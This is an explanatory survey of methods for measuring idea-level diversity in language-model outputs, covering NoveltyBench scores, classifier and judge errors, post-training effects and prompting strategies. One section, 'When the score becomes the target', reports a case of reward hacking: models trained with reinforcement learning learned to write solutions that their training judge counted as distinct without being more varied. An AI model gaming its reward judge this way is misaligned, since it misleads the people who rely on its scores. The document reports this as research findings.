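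4. Add it to the first group where the classifier finds a match, or start a new group if there is no match.
5. Repeat until every answer has a group, then count the groups.

The resulting score is called distinct_k, where k is the number of answers. It is unrelated to Distinct-n, despite the similar name. With a perfect classifier, distinct_5 would be 1 for set A and 5 for set B.

The count doesn't measure how evenly the answers are spread across ideas. A model that gives two ideas five times each scores 2, and so does a model that gives one idea nine times and another once. But two answers picked at random from the ten differ 56% of the time for the first model and 20% of the time for the second.

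### Counting only new and useful answers

Ten different answers are of little use if most of them are bad, so Zhang and colleagues also report a score that includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8, is the probability that the user asks for another answer after reading one. With ten answers, the fraction at the front is 0.2/0.893, or 0.224, so the first answer has a weight of 22% and the tenth 3%.

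If a model gives one answer of quality 8 ten times, only the first counts, and utility_k is 0.224 × 8, or about 1.8. Ten different answers of quality 5 score 5, because the ten weights add up to 1. Ten different answers with an average quality of 1.8 could also score about 1.8, so utility_k is hard to interpret without distinct_k. Utility_k also depends on when a new answer appears. Two different answers of quality 8 score 3.2 if the second comes right after the first, but 2.0 if it comes last.

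The quality scores depend on which reward model assigns them. The UK AI Security Institute's reimplementation of the benchmark gave GPT-4o mini a distinct_10 of 2.62, close to the original 2.65, but a utility score of 3.55 instead of 3.11. A difference in utility is expected because the reimplementation used a different, smaller reward model.

### What chat models scored in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 chat models, and twelve of them averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten. The table shows a selection.

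| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models gave the largest number of distinct answers, but the pattern was weaker among large models. GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus slightly more than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the small models' variety also had little value. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than three times as many distinct answers as Claude 3 Opus, but its utility was only 5% higher.

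*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the 100 hand-written prompts, the 0.6-billion-parameter version gave 8.85 distinct answers with a utility of 2.75, while the 8-billion-parameter version gave 4.20 with a utility of 4.21. The paper labels these scores "Base", which seems to mean the models before the paper's extra training, and probably not pretrained base models.

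None of the 20 models in the original test was a base model either, so the results cannot show how much variety post-training removed or how much of it a prompt brings back. Some later work has run base models on the same prompts, but measured variety without counting groups of answers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) took ten answers per prompt from each training stage of OLMo 2 7B and scored how surprising each answer was, given the earlier ones. The score fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 on *NoveltyBench* prompts, using measures of wording and embeddings.

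Every distinct_10 score on NoveltyBench's own leaderboard is exactly 1.00 higher than in the paper, while the utility scores are identical. GPT-4o mini, for instance, has 3.65 on the leaderboard and 2.65 in the paper, and the UK institute's rerun supports the paper's figure. Mixing the two sources could badly distort a comparison, since one extra group is a large error when most models score below three.

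### Which prompts helped

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting more varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They collected eight answers to each hand-written prompt, to match the eight people who had answered it. Paraphrasing the request each time helped only slightly, as did a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as "a producer of unique answers".

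In-context regeneration worked much better. All three models gave roughly as many distinct answers as the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility scores than the people did.

This comparison favours the models, because the people answered without seeing one another's replies. Two of them named Maryam Mirzakhani as a Fields Medal winner, a repeat that a model can avoid if its earlier answers are in the conversation. The problem is clearer with the die prompt. Eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die show 6.7 different numbers on average, and the eight people's invented rolls showed seven. A model that never repeated a number would score 8, more than either, although its rolls would be less random.

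The result also applies only to one patient user, since people who each ask once still get the narrower range of direct prompting.

### Scores for current models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *MemBubble*, a study of assistants that remember a user's past conversations. They also tested each model without memory, sampling ten separate answers per query at temperature 1. They counted the groups of answers and calculated the entropy of the group sizes, which is 0 bits if all ten answers are in one group and 3.3 bits if each is in its own group.

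| Model, without memory | Distinct answers in ten | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 | 1.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 | 1.41 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3.05 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 0.76 |

These numbers look a little higher than those from 2025, but the tests differ. Tan and colleagues used their own queries and kept only those where five trial answers from GPT-5.6 Luna had an entropy above 1.4 bits, which requires at least three groups with no more than two answers in each. This favoured queries that draw varied answers, particularly from Luna. They also used a language model to group the answers instead of the *NoveltyBench* classifier.

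The two tests have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. On the newer test, GPT-6 Sol gave 30% more distinct answers than Llama, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 18% fewer. Newer models evidently don't always give more varied answers, and even the best of them often repeated answers.

Memory narrowed the answers further, reducing the number of distinct answers by an average of 25% across six models and five memory systems. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, it named four different musicians in ten answers. With four of the five memory systems, it named the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny all ten times, because the user had once praised him. Prompts in a consumer app should therefore be tested with memory off.

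Tan and colleagues also retested two of the earlier prompting methods on GPT-5.6 Luna. The system prompt again had little effect, but rephrasing the query raised entropy with and without memory. They caution that answers to ten different wordings are not comparable with ten answers to one wording. A study that uses rephrasing to restore a chat model's variety should also reword the base model's prompt each time.

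### How classification errors distort the count

All the 2025 scores depend on the classifier, and the *NoveltyBench* paper gives two figures for its accuracy on the 100 test pairs, 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Both passages report an F1 score of 0.811, which combines the share of equivalent pairs the classifier found with the share of its matches that were right. That score is possible with 79 correct decisions out of 100 but not with 71, so the lower figure is probably a misprint. Even so, 79 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 70% and 86%.

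Errors at this rate can add up because each answer may go through several comparisons. Suppose the classifier misjudges 20% of equivalent pairs and 20% of different pairs, and its errors are independent. A model that repeats one idea ten times would then score about 2.0 instead of 1. A model that gives ten different ideas would score only about 5.5 instead of 10, because a new answer is counted only if the classifier doesn't falsely match it with any existing group. If the first were a chat model and the second its base model, measured retention would be 37% instead of the true 10%.

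Real errors are not independent, and the classifier must be more accurate than this on near-identical answers, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average count was only 1.76. But both kinds of error raise low counts and lower high ones, which makes a chat model look closer to its base model than it is.

Grouping also depends on the order of the answers. Suppose three suggestions for a weekend away are "Lisbon", "Lisbon or Porto" and "Porto". A classifier might reasonably match the combined answer with each of the others, but not match "Lisbon" with "Porto". If "Lisbon" and "Porto" come first, they form two groups. If the combined answer is first or second, the last answer is compared with a randomly chosen member of the existing group, so the count is equally likely to be one or two.

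Sorting answers into clear-cut groups requires equivalence to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. This fails in the Lisbon example. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers by whether they entail each other. It acknowledges that its groups can therefore depend on the order in which answers are compared, but reports no noticeable problem in practice. Short factual answers are probably easier to sort than stories or advice.

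*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids the order problem by putting any chain of matching answers in one group, so the three city breaks always form a single group. But one false match merges two groups that should be separate. With two groups of five answers, 25 pairs span both groups, and a false-match rate of 5% would merge them 72% of the time. Shuffling the answers several times and averaging the *NoveltyBench* counts is safer, though it does not correct the classifier's mistakes.

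Despite its errors, counting distinct answers can reveal losses of diversity that wording scores miss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only quality. The number of distinct answers in ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the wording score Distinct-4 only fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same training reduced distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31 but raised Distinct-4 from 91.7% to 94.6%.

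### Why "different" depends on the request

The definition of functional equivalence doesn't specify what would benefit a user. Li and colleagues asked one of their models four times to recommend one shop for a leather wallet, and it recommended the brand Bellroy twice. They count those two answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differed, though a buyer who wanted a second shop would consider them the same.

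Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, propose a separate definition for each of eight kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Answers differ if they have |
|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | different answers, which is undesirable |
| Question with many correct answers | different correct answers |
| Random choice | different options |
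| Problem with one solution | different methods |
| Open-ended practical problem | different solutions or methods |
| Question about history or society | different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | different tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | different viewpoints |

To test this, 11 professional annotators judged whether the two GPT-4o answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, without seeing the definitions, and another 11 judged the same pairs with the definitions. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so the definitions are close to what people already assume. The pairs covered every kind of request except problems with one solution, because several annotators could not follow the maths.

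The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the votes of the first group. The judges in the table are language models given the relevant definition.

| Measure | All pairs | Many correct answers | Random choice | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
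| *NoveltyBench* classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Embedding distance beat the classifier on six of the seven kinds of request. The classifier was slightly ahead on the seventh, open-ended practical problems, at 0.69 against 0.66. Embedding distance had its largest lead on questions with many correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country". Jain and colleagues classify 16 of the 100 hand-written *NoveltyBench* prompts as this kind.

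The classifier may do badly on these questions because it cannot distinguish name changes that matter from those that don't. A story is functionally the same after a character is renamed, but replacing Mirzakhani with Tao changes the answer to a question about the Fields Medal. The version that Li and colleagues trained on the same labels receives the two answers but not the prompt. If the original works the same way, it has to compare answers without the question that determines whether a name matters.

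Embedding distance may perform closer to the judges than the table suggests. The human labels are "same" or "different", while embedding distance is a continuous score. If half the pairs are different, even a distance that ranks every different pair above every same pair has a rank correlation of only about 0.87 with the labels, whereas a judge that answers yes or no can reach 1.00. Even with a perfect ranking, counting distinct answers requires someone to choose the distance at which two answers count as different.

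Each kind of request has only 15 pairs, drawn from five prompts, so the figures for individual columns are rough. The judges' overall advantage is more convincing than any single perfect score.

The definitions also affect which prompting methods look successful. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for different responses produced an average of about two different answers in every five responses, so at least one was wrong. Prompts that included the task's definition kept GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to one answer. On practical problems, questions about history or society, creative writing and advice, those prompts produced more distinct answers than the general requests did in all five models tested. Some of that gain may come from telling the models what the judges would look for, because the prompts and the judges used nearly the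 same definitions.

### Classifiers or language-model judges

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to the other study, which found GPT-4o much more accurate than the classifier. On 100 of the pairs labelled for *NoveltyBench*, their retrained classifier was right 78% of the time, about the same as the original, while GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini did worse.

The source of the labels probably explains part of the reversal. Both classifiers were trained on 1,000 pairs labelled by the same team, which gave them an advantage in matching that team's judgments. One member of the team was responsible for the labelling, whereas Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of 11 people from outside their team. The instructions also differed. Li and colleagues gave their judges one general definition for every request, while Jain and colleagues gave theirs specific definitions. Jain and colleagues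 did not report results for a judge without the specific definitions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

A judge can also group all the answers at once, which avoids contradictory judgments about pairs. Tan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the query and all ten answers in a single request. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement between groupings, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Across 100 sets of answers, the judge scored 0.76 and 0.79 against two human annotators, who scored 0.84 against each other.

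For current tests, a judge with a task-specific definition is the better choice, provided the researchers record the exact model and instructions. A classifier with public weights is cheaper and easier to reproduce, but the original *NoveltyBench* classifier reads at most 512 tokens (roughly 380 words), so it can miss a difference that appears late in a long story. Li and colleagues' version reads up to 8,192 tokens.

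Comparing a chat model with its base model raises a further difficulty, because the *NoveltyBench* classifier learned only from pairs of chat-model answers. A base model may answer the question and then begin another exercise, and nobody has published the classifier's accuracy on such text. Researchers should therefore label a sample of pairs from each model by hand and measure two error-related rates for the classifier or judge. Let h be the share of equivalent pairs that it correctly matches, and f the share of different pairs that it wrongly matches. If it matches a share r of all pairs, the true chance that two random answers are equivalent is

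q = (r − f) / (h − f).

The effective number of groups is 1/q. Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.1 for both models, and the judge matches 20% of the base model's pairs and 60% of the chat model's. Without the correction, the base model has 5.0 effective groups and the chat model has 1.7, so retention is 33%. With the correction, they have 8.0 and 1.6, so retention is 20%.

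## Detecting new wording around the same idea

A prompt that asks for variety can lead a chat model to change its ideas or only its wording. If only the wording changes, the model still shows idea-level collapse, meaning its answers repeat the same core content. Lexical scores can't distinguish the two outcomes, and embedding scores do so only partly. The widest published gap between lexical and embedding scores comes from an experiment on training, not prompting.

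### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with 12 versions trained from it. Three "Think" versions learned to reason step by step before answering, using about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Three "Instruct" versions started from the first Think version and learned to answer directly, using a broader mix of sources. Each group has one version after SFT, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

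Each model gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table compares the base model with the final Think model on five of the tasks. EAD is the length-adjusted count of different words and phrases, and distance is the mean cosine distance between embeddings.

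| Task | EAD, base | EAD, Think | Distance, base | Distance, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Contested values | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| School maths | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Short programs | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks. EAD, which measures wording, rose on ten and fell on five, so the researchers' statement that it stayed stable or increased is too general. On the story task, EAD more than tripled after post-training, so anyone who measured only wording would have concluded that the model's diversity had more than tripled.

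Karouzos and colleagues' scores don't establish their conclusion that post-trained models express identical content in varied phrasing, because nobody labelled the ideas in the answers. The Think model's stories had an average similarity of 0.80, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, which used a different embedding model, a fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas scored above that. On contested values, a score based on natural-language inference fell only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.04, and a score above 1 means that answers contradict each other more than they agree. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the Think model was still expressing opposing views in similar language or was just inconsistent.

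The stage at which variety disappeared depended on the training data. The Think line lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance during SFT and another 4% during DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38% and 23%. The Think and Instruct lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original distance, while the RL-Zero models kept 93%. The Instruct line lost less during SFT even though it started from the already narrowed Think model. On the median task, retraining on broader data restored 40% of the distance the Think model had lost.

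### Is the base model repeating itself?

The base model's stories have a very low EAD of 0.23. The researchers average the score over phrases of one to five tokens. Ordinary prose seldom repeats phrases of four or five tokens exactly, so those two lengths alone should bring the average to about 0.40, even if every shorter phrase were a repeat. The base model's stories score well below that, so they must repeat many long phrases word for word.

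Most of this repetition probably occurs within single stories, since the stories were far apart in meaning. Base models sampled at a low temperature often repeat themselves in a loop, and Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. Because EAD pools all 16 answers, one loop can greatly lower the score for the whole set. Suppose 15 stories of 700 words never repeat a four-word phrase, and a sixteenth repeats one paragraph for 10,000 words. The share of distinct four-word phrases then falls from nearly 100% to about 52%.

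Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. Switching the base model to its recommended sampling settings raised its EAD on stories from 0.23 to 0.36, but its embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. The sampling settings alone therefore account for about a fifth of the gap between the base and Think models. One RL-Zero model trained on programming had an EAD of 0.40 on stories, about 70% higher than the base model's 0.23. Its embedding distance was within 0.01 of the base model's, so there was no sign that its content was more varied.

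Repetition in the base model's text probably explains much of the rise in EAD on stories, but its exact share is unknown. The appendices give no rate of repetition, and they report output length only as an average over all 13 models.

It does not explain why embedding distance fell. By default, the embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, cuts off its input after 384 tokens, so a loop that starts after that point in a story could lower EAD without affecting the embedding score. The two scores may disagree partly because they cover different text.

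The split seen in Olmo 3 also appears in other models. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on story writing. The instruction-tuned versions used more varied vocabulary, but their sentences were less varied in meaning and even less varied in grammatical structure. So a reworded answer can keep the same sentence structure as well as the same idea.

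This is weaker evidence of idea-level collapse because Guo and colleagues compared sentences across stories written for many prompts, with one story per prompt, rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. This may be why they found that SFT barely changed the diversity of an earlier OLMo model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found large losses at that stage. Guo and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so repetitive loops may have lowered their base models' vocabulary scores too.

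### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues write that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining the model. They base this on an experiment in which they inserted an empty reasoning block before each answer to make the Think models skip their reasoning. If reasoning first had been narrowing the answers, skipping it should have made them more varied.

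The researchers tested no prompts designed to draw out varied answers, such as prompts that ask for a list, assign a persona or request something different from earlier answers. Their result therefore provides very little evidence about whether such prompts work.

The result also varies by task. The paper reports no recovery of diversity on any task, but its table shows a substantial rise on all three summarising tasks.

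| Summaries of | Distance kept, with reasoning | Distance kept, without | EAD, with | EAD, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 46% | 92% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 33% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BBC articles | 20% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The percentages are relative to the base model. Wording became less varied as embedding distance rose, the reverse of what happened with stories. The summaries also became much worse. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example, the share of cases where a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference fell from 98% with reasoning to 50% without. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably came from poor summaries. On the other 12 tasks, the change in embedding distance ranged from −0.06 to +0.05.

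### Asking for a startling metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues did test prompts. Before collecting any answers, they wrote five variations on "Write a metaphor about" a given topic:

- One added the word "creative".
- One asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
- One asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
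- One told the model to consider what most language models would write, then to choose a different approach.

Fifteen chat models answered the plain request and each of the five variations 50 times on each of 12 topics, for a total of 54,000 answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect overall. It raised the effective rank of a single model's answers (roughly, the number of directions in which their embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 on average.

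To find out whether the answers also contained more ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of 100 answers per topic under the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual answer. They repeated this with a second random sample.

| | Plain | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Commonest idea, share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
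| Commonest idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |

The change in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The most common idea appeared in a smaller share of answers, but the share that fit none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to 39–45%.

Those leftover answers make the null result hard to interpret, because the poet prompt may have added almost no ideas or more than doubled their number. The researchers counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it, so they would have left out an image that appeared in nine. For example, if 20% of the plain prompt's answers and 40% of the poet prompt's were leftovers, and each expressed an idea found in no other answer, counting them would raise the effective number of ideas to about 8 for the plain prompt and 20 for the poet prompt. If the leftovers were only muddled versions of the counted ideas, the numbers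 would stay near 3.3 and 4.0.

The rise in effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 is also not directly comparable with the idea counts, because it describes single models, while the idea labels pool answers from all 15. Across the pooled answers, effective rank rose 175% and the effective number of ideas rose 19%, a larger gap than the single-model figure suggests. Nobody has counted the ideas within each model's answers.

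The two relabelled prompts also show that a larger gain in embedding distance need not mean a larger gain in the diversity of ideas. Pooled Rao's Q rose by 30% under the poet prompt and only 10% under the prompt to avoid the usual answer, but the two prompts had almost the same effect on the number of ideas and on the most common idea's share. A researcher choosing between them by embedding score would have picked the poet prompt, even though its larger gain may mostly reflect style.

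The researchers tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the original variety either prompt restored.

### Same method, different algebra

Whether two metaphors share an idea can be a matter of taste. The question is easier in mathematics, because two correct solutions can look different and still use the same method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such solutions to test diversity scores directly in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They count two solutions as different approaches if the solutions use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of pure geometry.

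Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, with two people judging each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers decided the rest. The researchers then compared these judgments with two standard scores, one based on two-word phrases and the other on embeddings. Both scores sometimes rated solutions with the same idea as different and solutions with different ideas as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both scores rated the two discriminant solutions as less alike than the pair that used different methods.

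Lee and colleagues identify two causes. First, correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the problem and present the answer in similar ways. The median overlap in words was 61%, and both scores were much worse at distinguishing methods on problems with higher overlap. The second cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the method, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes made solutions with the same method score as further apart than solutions with different methods.

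They built a replacement in which GPT-5.2 reads all the correct solutions to a problem and groups them by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases but often labels close ones differently from the researchers. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

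They tested five scores against GPT-5.2's groups, using solutions from three base models. The scores included Self-BLEU, embedding distance and two designed for mathematics. All five usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. A standard score might therefore show that a prompt has restored some diversity after a complete collapse, but not whether the recovery was modest or large.

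### When the score becomes the target

Lee and colleagues also trained two small Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning, using several rewards meant to preserve diversity. The table gives the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
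| Added reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Added reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Added reward for embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. Most of the added rewards made this reduction worse, and none prevented it. The reward for varied wording did make wording more varied in the later part of training, but 81% of that gain came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

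Directly rewarding the number of approaches also failed to preserve diversity. When a Qwen model judged the approaches during training, the number it counted as distinct fell by only 18%, while GPT-5.2's count for the same solutions fell by 38%. The trained model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge counted as different.

A milder version of this could happen with prompts. If a researcher tries 30 prompts and keeps the one whose outputs a judge rates as most diverse, part of that prompt's lead may come from the judge's quirks. The final comparison should use a different judge and new questions.

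### Repeats between and within conversations

Counting ideas can also show where repetition comes from. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms. The first is that every new conversation with a chat model starts from the same distribution, whereas people's first ideas tend to differ because they have different knowledge and experience. The second is that earlier ideas in a conversation steer later ones, much as people become fixated on a theme.

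In their first study, 99 people each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view, and GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate conversations. In two further conditions, GPT-4o took on a different persona in each conversation, either a well-known fitness entrepreneur or an ordinary character picked at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. GPT-4o then sorted every idea by fitness area, psychological need and product form, which together allow 810 combinations.

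| Source of ideas | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Combinations in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, entrepreneurs | 164 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 9.5 |

Within a conversation, GPT-4o without a persona produced about one new category per idea, as people did. It fell behind people overall because different conversations covered the same categories. Ordinary personas gave the conversations different starting points but made each one more repetitive. In a second study, Deng and colleagues countered this repetition by having the model draft short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. Combined with ordinary personas, this method produced more varied ideas than people did.

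Shared starting points may be a growing problem. Ten first ideas from people covered about 14 of the 28 individual categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers chose categories over embeddings because embedding similarity was too low for some pairs of ideas and too high for others. Two people's suggestions to eat plenty of fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both had sensors, tracking and an app. The standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large with an embedding score as with categories. However, categories merge ideas that a buyer might consider different. A wristband that counts lifts and one that corrects lifting technique could easily fall into the same three categories.

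### A diagnostic procedure

The formula that splits average similarity into same-idea and different-idea pairs also works for embedding distance, so idea labels can show how much of an increase in distance comes from rewording. Suppose two prompts both raise the average distance from 0.20 to 0.26.

| | Plain request | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sharing an idea, p | 50% | 50% | 20% |
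| Distance, same idea | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Distance, different ideas | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Average distance, all pairs | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of ideas, 1/p | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Prompt A changed only the wording of the model's ideas, while prompt B made the model use more ideas. The average distance is the same for both prompts, so only the labels show the difference.

A full check takes five steps:

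1. Collect the same number of answers from the base model, the chat model with a plain request and the chat model with the new prompt. Measure how much each answer repeats itself, and report this separately from repetition between answers.
2. Decide what counts as one idea for the request, then label all the answers in random order with their source hidden. Keep ideas that occur only once, and use a separate label for answers with no clear idea.
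3. For each set, report a wording score, an embedding score, the effective number of ideas, the commonest idea's share and the share of answers with no clear idea.
4. Have a model paraphrase the plain-request answers without changing their ideas, check a sample by hand, and score them again. The change shows how far rewording alone can move the wording and embedding scores.
5. Ask people to label at least 100 pairs of answers, and have a second model from another developer repeat the labelling. Neither labelling model should have helped to choose the prompt.

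The next table gives the likeliest explanation for each pattern when a new prompt is compared with the plain request.

| Wording variety | Embedding distance | Number of ideas | Commonest idea's share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Down | The prompt draws out more ideas |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | The model rewords the same ideas |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Style or detail has changed, as with prompt A |
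| Up | Up | Flat | Down | The same ideas are more evenly spread, or the count misses rare ones |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Down | A few decisive words differ, such as names |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Flat | New rare ideas appear beside the same favourite |
| Up | Down | Flat or down | Flat or up | Ideas have narrowed, or the plain answers contain loops or off-topic text |

The share of answers that use the most common idea is usually more reliable than the number of ideas, because it doesn't depend on how the labeller divides up the rare answers. But it can miss changes among those answers, so both figures are needed. If the share of answers with no clear idea rises sharply, someone should read those answers before trusting either figure.

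The same table works for comparing a chat model with its base model, although loops and off-topic text are much more likely in that comparison. Labels can also show whether a prompt has brought back the base model's own ideas or only the same amount of variety. To test this, researchers should report the share of the base model's answers that express an idea the prompted chat model also produced.

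## Comparing models whose outputs differ in quality

Errors and off-topic text can inflate a base model's diversity score, so a chat model can seem less diverse mainly because it makes fewer errors. But discarding the bad answers can hide a real loss of diversity among the good ones.

Suppose a base model and a chat model each suggest a name for a bakery 16 times. The base model gives 12 different answers, but only six of the 16 are usable names, and those six include only five different names. The other ten answers are things like half a review or the start of a recipe. The chat model's 16 answers are all usable, but they include only six different names.

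| What is counted | Base model | Chat model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers of any quality, from 16 requests | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Different usable names, from 16 requests | 5 | 6 | 120% |
| Different usable names, from six usable answers | 5 | about 4 | about 80% |

The figure of about 4 holds if the chat model's six names are equally likely, since six draws then contain 6 × [1 − (5/6)^6] ≈ 4.0 different names on average.

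The number of usable names per 16 requests is the better measure for choosing a brainstorming model. Testing whether post-training narrowed the model's good answers requires comparing equal numbers of usable answers. Counting every answer suits neither purpose, because the base model's failed answers raise its diversity score.

The number of requests also affects which model comes out ahead, with small samples favouring the more reliable one. Suppose the base model has 20 equally likely usable names but still fails ten times in 16, while the chat model uses only its six. After 16 requests, the base model has produced about 5.3 different usable names and the chat model 5.7. After 64 requests, the base model has produced about 14 and the chat model six.

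### Variety among usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that preference training increases useful variety. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs. In the bakery example, it is 5/16 (31%) for the base model and 6/16 (38%) for the chat model.

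The experiments used models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tulu versions, and collected 32 outputs per prompt. The programming test used 108 competition problems with the actual task removed. Each prompt kept only the input format, an example input and the function's name and type, so a model could write any program that accepted the input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs. This method needs no judge and doesn't count renaming a variable as diversity. But the bar for validity is low, since a function that returns its input unchanged would pass.

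On this test, preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than base models, with an effect size of 1.29. (Effect size is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large.) When invalid outputs were included and diversity was measured by embedding distance, the same models were less varied than base models, with an effect size of −2.29.

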